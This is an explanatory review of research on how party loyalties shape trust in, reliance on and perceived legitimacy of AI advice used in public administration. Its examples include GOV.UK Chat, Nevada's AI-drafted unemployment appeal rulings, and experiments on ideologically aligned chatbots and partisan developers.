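# Partisan trust and the legitimacy of AI advice in public administration

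## AI advice from government and what makes it legitimate

AI advice in public administration is information, a recommendation or a risk score that an artificial intelligence system gives to a citizen, an official or a policymaker. Governments use it to answer tax questions, draft rulings on benefit claims, flag case files for review, and help politicians think through policy. Much of the newer advice comes from large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, which developers train on large amounts of text and which answer in ordinary language.

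Party loyalties can affect how people respond to AI advice from government, even on a routine subject such as a parking permit, because elected politicians of some party run the public body that gives the advice, and people may have opinions about the politics of the company that built the model. Most research on how much this matters comes from the United States, where researchers compare how people respond to co-partisans (people or bodies of their own party) and out-partisans (those of the opposing party).

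### Four uses

Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers citizens' questions from GOV.UK's 80,000 pages of guidance. It launched officially in the government's phone app in May 2026, after a quiet release in March. In the weeks after the March release, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, and demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to the Government Digital Service's launch notice, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The Government Digital Service says the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice". That is fair in the everyday sense of the word, but AI advice in the wide sense includes information, which people also act on, as when a parent claims childcare support because of an answer.

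GOV.UK Chat uses a model from Anthropic. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official help page, identifies it as the LLM that also runs the company's own chatbot, Claude. A citizen therefore has two bodies to trust or distrust, the developer that built the model and the agency that deploys it and is responsible for its use. Each reply also links to the guidance pages behind it. These links are part of the chatbot's provenance, meaning information on where an AI system and its answers come from.

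Nevada plans to use AI much more directly in deciding unemployment appeals. When someone appeals a ruling on their benefits, a state employee acting as a referee holds a hearing and writes a decision within 30 days. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, published by The Nevada Independent in March 2026, reported that a Google-run tool would review the hearing record and documents, check the relevant law and produce a ruling that the referee would have to approve. At the time, the rollout was due within weeks.

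Nevada also uses a risk score in food aid. Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that software from the analytics company SAS scores potential errors in the state's caseload for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food-aid scheme, so that caseworkers can start with the most likely mistakes. The motive is financial. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, and SAS put Nevada's possible penalty at $52 million.

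Governments also use AI for policy advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a "second opinion" on running the country. Critics answered that voters had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). Parliament still confirmed him for another term in November 2026 (Cole, 2026, *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*). ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to go further by drafting federal regulations with Google's Gemini, and that a presenter had told staff the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing. If a model writes that much of a regulation, it is hard to separate its advice from the department's decision.

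Different people judge the advice in these uses. A GOV.UK user sees the answer and can check the link. A SNAP recipient may never see the score that led a caseworker to review their file, so the caseworker decides whether to accept advice that affects the recipient.

### Who has a say, how it is done, how well it turns out

Legitimacy is people's belief that a body or procedure has the right to decide or advise, even when they dislike the result. That last condition matters most, because anyone can accept a ruling in their favor.

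Political scientists trace perceived legitimacy to three sources. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) takes two from Fritz Scharpf: input legitimacy, which comes from citizens having a say, and output legitimacy, which comes from results that solve people's problems. Later scholars added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-making process is open, competent and accountable.

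A cook in Nevada who loses a job, is denied unemployment benefits and appeals has little direct input into the use of the AI tool, because claimants need not consent before it handles their case. State senator Dina Neal, a Democrat whose bill on AI oversight failed in 2025, objected that Nevada was contracting away citizens' rights "without their consent, without their knowledge". The agency can reply that state officials approved the Google contract in August 2024 and that those officials answer indirectly to voters, which does give the cook a real but limited say.

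Even if the tool speeds up appeals, the cook still gets a hearing and a human signature. *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the state's own account of the tool, published by the association of state chief information officers (NASCIO), also claims that AI will apply the statutes more consistently from case to case. In tests on old appeals, however, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The agency's director said both faults were fixed. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, worried more that the referees might put too much trust in the AI's ruling. They would then be signing rulings without really checking them.

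Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it, although human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. The contract requires a 90% success rate, measured by whether state workers judged the ruling correct. The harm done by one bad draft in ten depends on whether the referee catches it, so the quality of the output depends on the quality of the process.

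Evidence about one source of legitimacy does not answer a complaint about another, so making a tool faster does not address Neal's concern about consent. Starke and Lünich make a related point that citizens may find a system illegitimate even if it is accurate, fair and transparent. They also define perceived output legitimacy to include both whether a decision reaches its goal and whether people like it, and party loyalty can easily influence what people like.

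### Trust, acceptance, reliance and compliance

Researchers in this field rely heavily, probably too heavily, on the word "trust". Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that the word appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth focused specifically on trust.

Trust, in the strict sense, is a stated belief that a source is reliable and well-intentioned. Biały and colleagues define acceptance as a willingness to use the system. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the advice shape a decision, for example by leaving something unchecked. Compliance is doing what the advice recommends. A Nevada referee who uses the AI's summary of the evidence but rules against its recommendation has relied on it without complying. A referee who thinks little of the tool but signs every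 draft because the queue is long complies without trusting it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares participants' answers on a trust questionnaire with how far they followed an AI's recommendations. People who reported more trust tended to follow the AI more, with a correlation of .425 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect positive one. Squaring the correlation shows that the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

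*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked with versions of an AI that differed in warmth and in how closely they tailored their replies to the person. Afterwards, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection, whichever version they had talked with. Of the kinds of trust analysed, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. A finding that people feel warmly towards a like-minded AI is therefore a doubtful basis for predicting their behaviour. A general readiness to trust also did not predict reliance on AI help in the earlier studies that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reviews.

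Even equal trust scores can hide different judgments. Participants in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) rated financial advice in the style of an online community higher than AI-style advice on its message and safety, but lower on the source's knowledge. These differences roughly cancelled out, and overall trust in the two was statistically indistinguishable. The paper recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and, where possible, observing what people do.

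People who tell pollsters they distrust government AI may still follow its advice. High compliance does not show that the advice is legitimate, especially in a benefits office, where the claimant may have no alternative. Little is known about how much stated trust and compliance differ in government work, since only 21 of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed concern public administration.

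### How party gets in

A source cue is a fact about who stands behind a piece of advice that people use as a shortcut for judging it. For example, the Transportation Department's general counsel told colleagues that President Trump was "very excited about" the department's plan to draft rules with AI, according to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed. That fact alone may make Republicans more supportive of AI-drafted rules and Democrats less supportive, before they have read any. An AI's developer can also be a source cue. Its effect depends on perceived developer ideology, which is the political side people believe the developer is on, rightly or wrongly. Ideological fit is the match between a person's own politics and the politics they attribute to the system.

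In motivated reasoning, people judge the evidence or the source by whether it supports what they already want to believe. SAS reported that its software helped Nevada caseworkers find $130,000 a month in SNAP overpayments during the first two months. Someone who thinks food aid wastes money may take that figure as proof and never ask how many of the software's flags were false. Someone who fears wrongful refusals may think at once of MiDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. Both facts are relevant, but each person's reasoning is motivated because they check only the fact they don't welcome.

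*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that fit both party cues and motivated reasoning. How similar people think an adviser is to them can affect whether they take the advice, which is how a party cue would work. People can also scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, as motivated reasoning would predict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cautions that people might place high trust in a system that aligns with them without properly assessing its advice.

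An experimenter can separate the routes by changing the label while keeping the advice fixed, or by changing the advice while keeping the label fixed. Outside the laboratory, the routes influence each other. A person who dislikes an answer may decide that the AI favours the other side, which researchers call perceived slant, and use that belief as a cue when judging the next answer. Some of what looks like motivated reasoning can also be reasonable, because someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to doubt a source that contradicts it.

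### Reading the experiments

An ordinary survey can show that Democrats trust a system less than Republicans do, but not why, because the two groups also differ in age, schooling and much else. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group different information and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in answers to the information if it is too large to be due to chance.

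Starke and Lünich ran an experiment with 572 people on how the European Union's annual budget should be decided. It compared politicians deciding alone, an AI system deciding alone, and politicians choosing among an AI's suggestions. Respondents rated the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, as the most democratic and tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterward. The experiment measured how people perceived arrangements described to them and did not involve any actual budget decisions.

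In experiments on party, researchers can randomize the label but not the reader's party. They can establish that a label lowers trust among Republicans, but not whether the reason is being a Republican or something that tends to go with it. Party comparisons also need large samples. With two parties of equal size, the difference between a label's effect on one and its effect on the other has twice the margin of error of the label's overall effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many respondents. Finding no party difference in a sample of a few hundred is therefore weak evidence that the parties respond alike.

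In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between profiles whose features vary at random. One AI system might come from a company with a liberal reputation, have 95% accuracy and require a human signature, while the other has a conservative maker, 90% accuracy and no signature. From many such choices, researchers calculate how much each feature changes the chance that people pick a profile, averaged over all the other features. If respondents picked 58% of the profiles with a signature and 42% of those without, the signature's effect would be 16 percentage points. Researchers can therefore compare the effect of a developer's political reputation directly with the effects of accuracy and oversight. However, respondents who are forced to choose may find both systems unacceptable. Averages can also hide partisan differences. In an evenly divided sample, a developer that gains ten points among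 Democrats and loses ten among Republicans would appear to have no effect.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often report a standardized effect, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). If trust is measured from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of d = 0.2 is a difference of 0.3 points, which is small by convention. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group then scores above about 58% of the lower group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Starke and Lünich would have had roughly 190 people in each group after an even split. With groups of that size, the margin of error on d is itself about 0.2, so a study could easily fail to detect an effect of 0.2.

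A small change in trust probably produces an even smaller change in behaviour. If the .425 correlation between stated trust and following advice were entirely causal, a shift of 0.2 in trust would change behaviour by less than 0.1 standard deviations. This is a rough estimate, and it assumes that party affects behaviour only through trust.

### Three views and four questions

Some think people trust AI from their own political side and resist AI that seems to come from the other, so the governing party and the developer's reputation affect how people judge the system's recommendations. Others see AI as a neutral alternative to the other party, and think people who would never trust an opposing party's official might trust a machine. Those who emphasise institutions and safeguards think both groups overstate the role of party, and that people mostly want competent agencies, accurate results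 and a human who answers for mistakes. They disagree on four questions. Does trust in government AI depend on which party governs? Does distrust of a developer change what people do, or only what they tell researchers? Do even-handed answers win trust in both parties, or does each side still see bias in them? Can disclosure, audits and purchasing rules restore trust among people who have already lost it?

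## The view that people trust AI from their own political side

Most people who receive AI advice have no practical way to check it. A claimant in Nevada, for example, cannot retrace how a model assessed the record of a benefits hearing. According to the partisan view, people judge the source instead. In a divided country, the politics of the governing party or the developer may be one of the few things they think they know about that source.

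He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...*, treat asking a chatbot to check a claim as delegating a job to an agent. Users know little beforehand about the chatbot's training, its competence in the subject or its biases, so they face what economists call adverse selection, the difficulty of telling good agents from bad ones before relying on them.

Someone who doesn't dislike the other party could still have good reason to doubt an AI from that side. Suppose a voter thinks a tax cut is as likely as not to pay for itself, and asks an AI that the voter expects to be right 80% of the time. If the AI answers "no", the voter should be 80% confident that the cut won't pay for itself. But suppose the voter thinks the developer dislikes tax cuts, and so expects the AI to answer "no" 90% of the time when the cut won't pay for itself and 60% of the time when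 it will. The same answer should then raise the voter's confidence only from 50% to 60%, since 90 of every 150 "no" answers would be right. The voter is reasoning correctly in discounting the advice because of the developer's politics, as long as the suspicion is true.

People can also favour their own side for reasons other than accuracy. For example, they may avoid a tool they believe is accurate because they dislike the people who made it. Proving that the tool is accurate should win back users who doubt its answers, but it has no obvious effect on users who only dislike its developer.

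### Ideological fit

*When AI is (not) in your camp*, a preprint, is the fullest test of this view. It covers five preregistered studies with a total of 3,293 people from the United States and Germany, so the findings do not depend on American parties alone.

In Studies 1, 2 and 4, conservatives trusted conservative chatbots more and liberals trusted liberal ones more. The research included both correlational designs and experiments, and it is unclear from the abstract which of these three studies were correlational. This matters because a correlation could run backwards, since people who already like a chatbot may assume that it shares their politics.

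Studies 3a and 3b avoid that problem because the researchers directly manipulated how similar the chatbot seemed to participants. Greater similarity increased both trust and the intention to use the chatbot. These two studies are the best evidence that perceived similarity causes trust, though people who intend to use a chatbot may not go on to use it.

In one Study 4 task, participants made real decisions about donating to a charity. The chatbot's recommendation influenced the decisions of participants who were unfamiliar with the charity, which fits the idea that people rely on the adviser when they cannot judge the advice. But the analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance. Testing five independent subgroups at the usual 5% level, for example, gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The researchers also report only that recommendations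 influenced giving, not that a like-minded chatbot influenced people more than an opposed one.

People may not experience this as taking sides. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments with 513 people on politically biased text and images. Participants who thought the content matched their own politics took the match as a sign that the AI was objective. They also accepted the AI more, relied on it more, and were more willing to give it access to sensitive smartphone functions and to endorse its use in loan approval and social media moderation. The size of these effects is uncertain because the experiments averaged about 170 people each, and even a simple comparison of two groups that size would have a margin of error of around 0.3 on Cohen's d.

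*Artificial Ideologies*, a conference paper from August 2026, also links agreement with perceived objectivity. In its first study, 483 people used an AI assistant that either presented itself as neutral or shared their views on politics, race or gender. Participants rated the like-minded assistant as more objective than the neutral one, and those who saw it as objective were more willing to let it make decisions. Conservatives responded especially strongly on politics and race.

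In the second study, 636 people used a like-minded or neutral AI, which argued against their position on a zoning ballot measure before they voted on it. Liberals who received the AI's recommendation were less likely to support the measure, while conservatives' support did not change. Conservatives had responded more strongly to a like-minded AI when rating it, but only liberals followed the AI's advice, which is another reason to distinguish trust from compliance.

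The similarity and objectivity explanations rely on mediation analysis, a statistical method that provides weaker evidence than its name suggests. Researchers estimate how much a like-minded AI raises perceived objectivity and how much willingness to let the AI decide rises with perceived objectivity, then multiply the two. If a like-minded AI raises perceived objectivity by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation is associated with 0.6 more willingness, the estimated effect through objectivity is 0.3. But the researchers randomize only the AI's politics, not whether participants find it objective, so something else, such as how much they enjoyed the conversation, could raise both ratings and inflate the 0.6. People may also decide to trust the AI first and call it objective afterwards.

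Supporters of the view can answer that Studies 3a and 3b manipulated similarity itself, which is the right remedy. But those manipulations do not settle what role objectivity plays.

### Developers with a party

In these studies, the chatbot itself seemed to lean politically. An agency that buys a model for routine work faces a slightly different problem, because the model's answers may be apolitical while the company behind it has a political reputation. Johannes Chen's *Artificial (Partisan) Intelligence?* examined this problem through a survey and a controlled online experiment. People were less likely to access and use an AI system when they thought its developer's political affiliation differed from their own.

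Chen concluded that these users avoided systems from out-partisan developers because of in-group bias, a preference for one's own side as such. The voter with the tax question would avoid such a system because they thought it less accurate, but Chen found that estimates of accuracy did not explain these users' avoidance. Neither did trust calibration, which is how well people's trust tracks a system's actual reliability.

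This finding is central to the partisan view, but the public evidence for it is thin. Only a seminar abstract appears to be public, and it contains no sample size or effect size. Chen's publication list, on Goethe University Frankfurt's page *Dr. Johannes Chen*, includes a 2024 dissertation on human-AI collaboration but no paper on this experiment.

Chen's conclusion also depends on ruling out other explanations, and at least one more is possible. Activists started the QuitGPT boycott after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. A subscriber could join the boycott to avoid paying for such donations, even if they thought ChatGPT was accurate and had nothing against Republicans in general.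 That motive should be weaker when the service is free to use, although taxpayers still pay for the government's contract.

Chen's result is in some tension with the two papers that connect acceptance with perceived objectivity. Users who see answers that may be slanted have a reason to doubt the next one, but they can learn little from a developer's party affiliation about whether the system works. An agency could therefore use evidence to reassure people about slant, but would find it much harder to answer an objection to the company.

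### How an AI acquires a political side

In 1870, almost 90% of American urban dailies that covered politics advertised a connection to a party, according to historical research discussed in *AI's Political Architecture*. Most AI developers don't advertise one, so people have to infer a developer's politics from what they hear and see.

Much of what people hear about bias in AI comes from politicians. Trump has frequently called AI "woke", while prominent Democrats have warned that models may reproduce biases against social groups, as DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) note in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Trump also signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", to limit federal purchases to LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

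In a nationally representative US survey experiment, *Polarized platforms?* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2023) found that cues from people's own party made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see the algorithms that select news on social media platforms such as Facebook and Twitter as biased. Democrats also responded to cues from the other party, but Republicans did not. A party leader who attacks a government chatbot might therefore change the opinions of people who have never used it, though the difference between the parties may not hold for chatbots.

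Company leaders also give political cues. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's household gave about a quarter of the $102 million that MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of 2025, based on figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes other gestures towards the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg apologized for "too much censorship", and Apple's Tim Cook gave Trump a plaque with a 24-karat gold base.

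Two people can place the same AI developer on opposite political sides even if each knows only true facts about it. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, can look like an ally of either party. For their experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison could show Democrats a picture of him with Trump, and show Republicans one of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

Users also draw conclusions from a chatbot's answers. Google's Gemini angered conservatives when it generated historically inaccurate images of Nazis, America's founders and 19th-century senators. *Hijacking algorithmic bias* (Cohen and Toch, 2026) examined the "experiments" with ChatGPT that conservative users posted on X between February and June 2023. Some mocked the chatbot, and some coordinated their posts. People who saw these posts saw only a selection of answers, presumably the ones that looked worst, and may have formed an opinion of ChatGPT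 without asking it anything.

A chatbot's answers can lean a different way politically from its owner. Elon Musk called one answer from Grok, his company's chatbot, "idiotic" and released a new version the next day that answered differently. In Brookings' tests, Grok had moved right on one political quiz, but its answers to another placed it among "establishment liberals". Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but gave answers that scored as liberal. People who judge these chatbots by their owners will probably disagree with people who judge them by their answers.

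A developer's standing with each party can change within a couple of years. In the annual Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's gap was 1 point, even though the company had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Each company's score was based on 325 people. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for a party gap would be about 4 points. OpenAI's shift would then be too large to attribute to chance, while Anthropic could be slightly more popular with either party.

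The poll measured reputation, which is only indirect evidence of how people perceive a developer's ideology, and some Republicans may like OpenAI more because Trump has embraced AI in general. Even so, public contracts often run for years, so an agency could choose a developer with no partisan reputation that gains one before the contract ends.

### From chatbots to government advice

The obvious weakness of the partisan view is that nearly all its evidence concerns commercial chatbots, or chatbots that researchers built to resemble them, and often political subjects. People have much less ideology to detect in an answer about vehicle tax. GOV.UK Chat's users would have to look at a help page to learn that Anthropic makes its model, and many would not connect the name with a political side.

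People may miss a slant even on a sensitive subject. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment from 2026, participants judged advice with a conservative, liberal or neutral slant on a morally sensitive health question. On a scale where 3 meant no political bias and lower scores meant a conservative bias, they rated the conservative advice 2.80 on average, the neutral advice 3.03 and the liberal advice 3.12. The difference between the liberal and neutral ratings was small enough to be due to chance. The median rating in every group was that the advice was not biased, and how participants voted made no significant difference. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, most people who received no warning about bias also had no strong opinion on ChatGPT's politics. When users neither notice a slant nor know the developer, ideological fit can have little effect on their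 trust.

He and colleagues made the AI's political leaning much more obvious. They turned an OpenAI model into two fact-checking chatbots. One searched only left-leaning outlets, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other searched only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each was also instructed to reflect the matching ideology. In the first of two experiments, 412 US adults rated their trust in eight political headlines, checked four of them with each chatbot and then rated them again.

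Across both experiments, which involved 705 people in total, the fact-checkers raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even among people on the opposite political side. A chatbot politically distant from the reader was less effective only when it confirmed a true headline that was also distant from the reader's politics. The fact-checkers also changed people's trust when the fact-checks were wrong. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2024) likewise found that people moved towards a slanted model's position even when they belonged to the opposing party.

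These results are compatible with Chen's. The study by He and colleagues required participants to have at least one exchange with the chatbot about each headline, whereas Chen's participants could choose not to use the AI. Party may therefore affect whether people open a tool more than it affects what they believe after using it. In government, party would then matter more for a citizen who can phone the office instead of asking a chatbot than for a claimant whose agency has already run the case through its system.

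Figures on everyday use give the view less support. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) analysed a Gallup panel of American workers and found that 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, against 22.5% of Republicans. The gap disappeared once they controlled for education, industry and occupation. Yet Republicans are warmer towards AI. Axios reported that 44% of them had become more positive about it over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Party evidently predicts what people think of AI better than whether they use it at work. However, Bloom and Makridis studied AI use in general, so their figures would not show whether workers switched developers for political reasons, and many workers use whatever their employer provides.

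Research on human messengers also suggests that party cues affect trust in the messenger much more than views on the issue. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* compares co-partisan and out-partisan sources of information about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. In both parties, a co-partisan source raised support for the technology by about a third as much as it raised trust in the messenger. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust rose by 1.03 points among Republicans and 1.26 among Democrats, while support rose by 0.37 and 0.41 points, respectively. If AI developers act as party cues in the same way, a large partisan gap in trust could accompany a much smaller gap in what people accept.

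Defenders of the partisan view reply that these tests were done before most people had connected AI with a party. Governments use models from developers whose donations and quarrels are in the news, and those connections are multiplying. People do react when researchers point out a connection. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT became less persuasive after a short warning that it was biased against the respondent's party. On this argument, today's weak effects are a poor guide to how people will respond once a developer's politics are as familiar as a television channel's.

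The reply is a plausible forecast, but an experiment measuring what people give up to avoid an AI from the other side would be better evidence. Yiting Chen, Shan and Yang (2026) have registered one in *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*, with 300 people planned for its political part. Participants act as employers and divide tasks between a human worker from their own party and an AI whose answers lean towards one party or the other. Over 22 rounds the researchers vary how much each worker earns per task, and participants' own bonuses depend on their choices. If participants accept lower earnings to avoid an AI that leans towards the other party, the researchers can calculate how much money they are willing to give up. They have not yet published results.

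Research on policy advice is closer to government work than most of the chatbot studies. In *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025) examined how political orientation affects attitudes towards AI in policy-making. They describe the partisan bias in accepting algorithmic advisers as symmetrical between liberals and conservatives.

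## The view that AI is a neutral alternative to the other party

On this view, people compare a government's AI with whoever would otherwise make the decision, and in a divided country that is often someone from a party they dislike. An AI system does not belong to a party, run for election or depend on a politician for its position. A Democrat who distrusts a Republican official can therefore prefer AI without thinking highly of it, simply because they think it is less likely to favour Republicans.

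The view predicts that people will prefer an official from their own party to AI, and AI to an official from the other party. The same system could then attract Democrats under a Republican administration and Republicans under a Democratic one.

Scholars of public administration make a similar argument about race and background. According to the theory of representative bureaucracy, citizens view public services more favourably when public servants share their background. *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller and Keiser, 2021) applied that theory to automation. A machine shares nobody's background, so replacing a public servant with one is a loss for citizens who shared that servant's background, but perhaps not for other citizens.

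### Letting AI set interest rates

The main evidence comes from DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*. In the summer of 2024, they asked about 2,500 people in the United States whether they would support AI setting the base interest rate, the job of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The researchers expected people to prefer someone from their own party to AI, but to become more willing to hand the decision to AI when someone from the other party was in charge.

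To test this, the researchers had to change which party people associated with the Fed while keeping everything else about it the same, preferably without lying. Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Fed, was chosen by Donald Trump in 2017 and renominated by Joe Biden in 2021 (Fortune, 2024). The researchers could therefore truthfully link the same chair to a Republican president for some respondents and to a Democratic one for others.

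An earlier YouGov survey shows how much it can matter who appointed an official. Americans were largely split on whether Biden should have reappointed Powell, according to NBCLX's *Dems, Republicans Share Similar Views of U.S. Inflation Czar*. When the pollsters added that Trump had first appointed Powell, Republicans became nearly three times as likely to support the reappointment, and Democrats nearly twice as likely to oppose it.

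In *Ad Machina*, people who learned that the other party's president had appointed Powell supported AI more than people who learned that their own party's president had, as the neutral-alternative view predicts. But the comparison is between two party labels, so part of the gap may come from people who were reassured by their own president's choice and saw less need for AI. The gap also doesn't show how high support was. If support rose from 10% to 15%, most people would still want Powell to decide.

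### What "over 45%" means

DiGiuseppe and his co-authors estimate that coming to see Powell as an out-partisan had an effect of "over 45%". This is a complier average causal effect (CACE), the average effect on people whose perception of Powell changed because of what the researchers told them.

Reading that Trump had appointed Powell would not change how everyone saw him. Trump considered firing Powell in 2018 and said in early 2024 that he would replace him, so a Republican who remembered this might still see Powell as an opponent. Because the sample includes such people, a simple comparison of the two groups understates the effect on everyone else.

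An invented example shows how researchers correct for this. Suppose 1,000 people read that their own party's president appointed Powell. Afterwards, 20% of them see him as an out-partisan and 30% support AI setting rates. Another 1,000 read that the other party's president appointed him, and 60% see him as an out-partisan and 36% support AI. The information changed how 40% of people see Powell and raised support for AI by 6 percentage points. If all the extra support came from the people whose perception changed, the effect among them is 6 divided by 0.40, or 15 percentage points.

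Suppose also that 30% of those people would have supported AI if they had seen Powell as a co-partisan. Their support then rises from 30% to 45%, an increase of 15 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. The abstract of *Ad Machina* gives "over 45%" without a unit, so the figure could be either kind of increase.

In a conference abstract on the same experiment, DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern reported that support for an AI decision maker rose by 35% of a standard deviation when respondents were led to believe that Powell was an out-partisan. The later figure of 45 is most likely also a percentage of a standard deviation, although it is unclear why it is larger. An effect of 45 percentage points would mean that nearly half of the people whose perception of Powell changed came to support an AI decision maker because of a fact about his appointment, which is hard to believe.

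An effect of 0.45 standard deviations would still be considerable. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who came to see Powell as an out-partisan would support AI more strongly than about 67% of comparable people who saw him as a co-partisan.

The calculation assumes that the information affects support for AI only by changing which party people associate with Powell. But Biden's name might also remind Republicans of high inflation and make any change at the Fed look attractive. If this accounted for 2 of the 6 points in the invented example, the true effect would be 10 points, not 15. The CACE also describes only the people whose perception changed, probably those who knew least about Powell. And the Fed may have been an unusually good place to find such an effect in 2024. Trust in it had been highest in the president's party every year from 2001 to 2023, but *Partisan Trust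 in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2025) no longer found this pattern in early 2025.

### AI against the status quo

DiGiuseppe and his co-authors varied the official's politics, while Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina looked at the politics of the policy. Cornil and colleagues found that liberals accepted AI in policy-making more readily when the policy leaned conservative, and conservatives when it leaned liberal. They conclude that people judge AI by whether it could disrupt a status quo they dislike. For example, a liberal who objects to strict work requirements for food aid might welcome an AI review of them because almost any change would be an improvement, while a conservative who supports the requirements has more to lose from a review.

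People's ratings of impartiality followed the same pattern. Both liberals and conservatives found AI more impartial when the policy leaned toward the other side. They seem to want the policy changed first, and then to describe the AI that might change it as impartial. If people turned to AI because it is neutral, they should find it about equally impartial whichever side's policy was at stake.

The pattern seems specific to AI, since Cornil and colleagues did not find it for academics or consultants, who might also recommend a change. Perhaps people think they already know how academics vote and who pays consultants, but can still hope that an unfamiliar AI will recommend the change they want. This is a guess, but it would explain why AI in particular appeals to whichever side is losing.

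The strength of these findings is hard to judge because the public abstracts omit the study designs, sample sizes and effect sizes. These omissions matter most for the claim of symmetry, because a small study could easily miss a real difference between liberals and conservatives.

If Cornil and colleagues are right, an agency can't count on keeping the supporters it wins this way. Liberals who welcome an AI review of a conservative policy would become less favourable to AI once its advice had moved the policy to the left, and conservatives would become more favourable.

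### Do conservatives or liberals accept algorithms more?

Cornil and colleagues offer their theory to explain mixed findings in earlier research. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) found in five survey experiments that more conservative people were less comfortable with AI and trusted it less, because they saw it as riskier.

*Swipe right* (Paul, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Across six studies with 1,548 people, conservatives were more likely than liberals to accept AI recommendations for films, music and recipes. Paul and colleagues attribute this to conservatives' stronger preference for consistency, because most people assume that such recommendations are based on their own past choices. The gap shrank when people realised that the AI had no information about those choices.

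In one of these studies, participants chose between a music app that relied on their listening history and one that offered surprises. Conservatives were significantly more likely to choose the familiar music, while liberals were more evenly split (Dolan, 2025, *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds*). The researchers also advertised an AI-made playlist on Facebook and got higher click-through rates in conservative areas. That test measured real behaviour, but only by area, so the people who clicked in conservative areas may not have been conservatives.

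The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern AI with different risks. A bad playlist wastes a few minutes, while Castelo and Ward were interested in AI that drives cars, diagnoses diseases or gives legal advice. A cautious person can sensibly welcome AI that repeats what they already like and resist AI that might do serious harm. In government, a chatbot that explains existing tax rules is closer to the first kind, and an AI that proposes new rules is closer to the second. Conservatives might therefore accept the chatbot and reject the AI that proposes rules, whichever party is in power.

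The theory of Cornil and colleagues can't explain the playlist results, because there is no liberal or conservative policy for the AI to disrupt. It is more useful for research on government, where many studies took place under a particular administration. For example, *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* surveyed Israelis during the first protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the judiciary. It predicted that leftists would be more supportive of AI in government because they tend to be more open to change. But leftists also had an obvious reason to want someone other than that government making decisions, so greater support on the left would fit either explanation.

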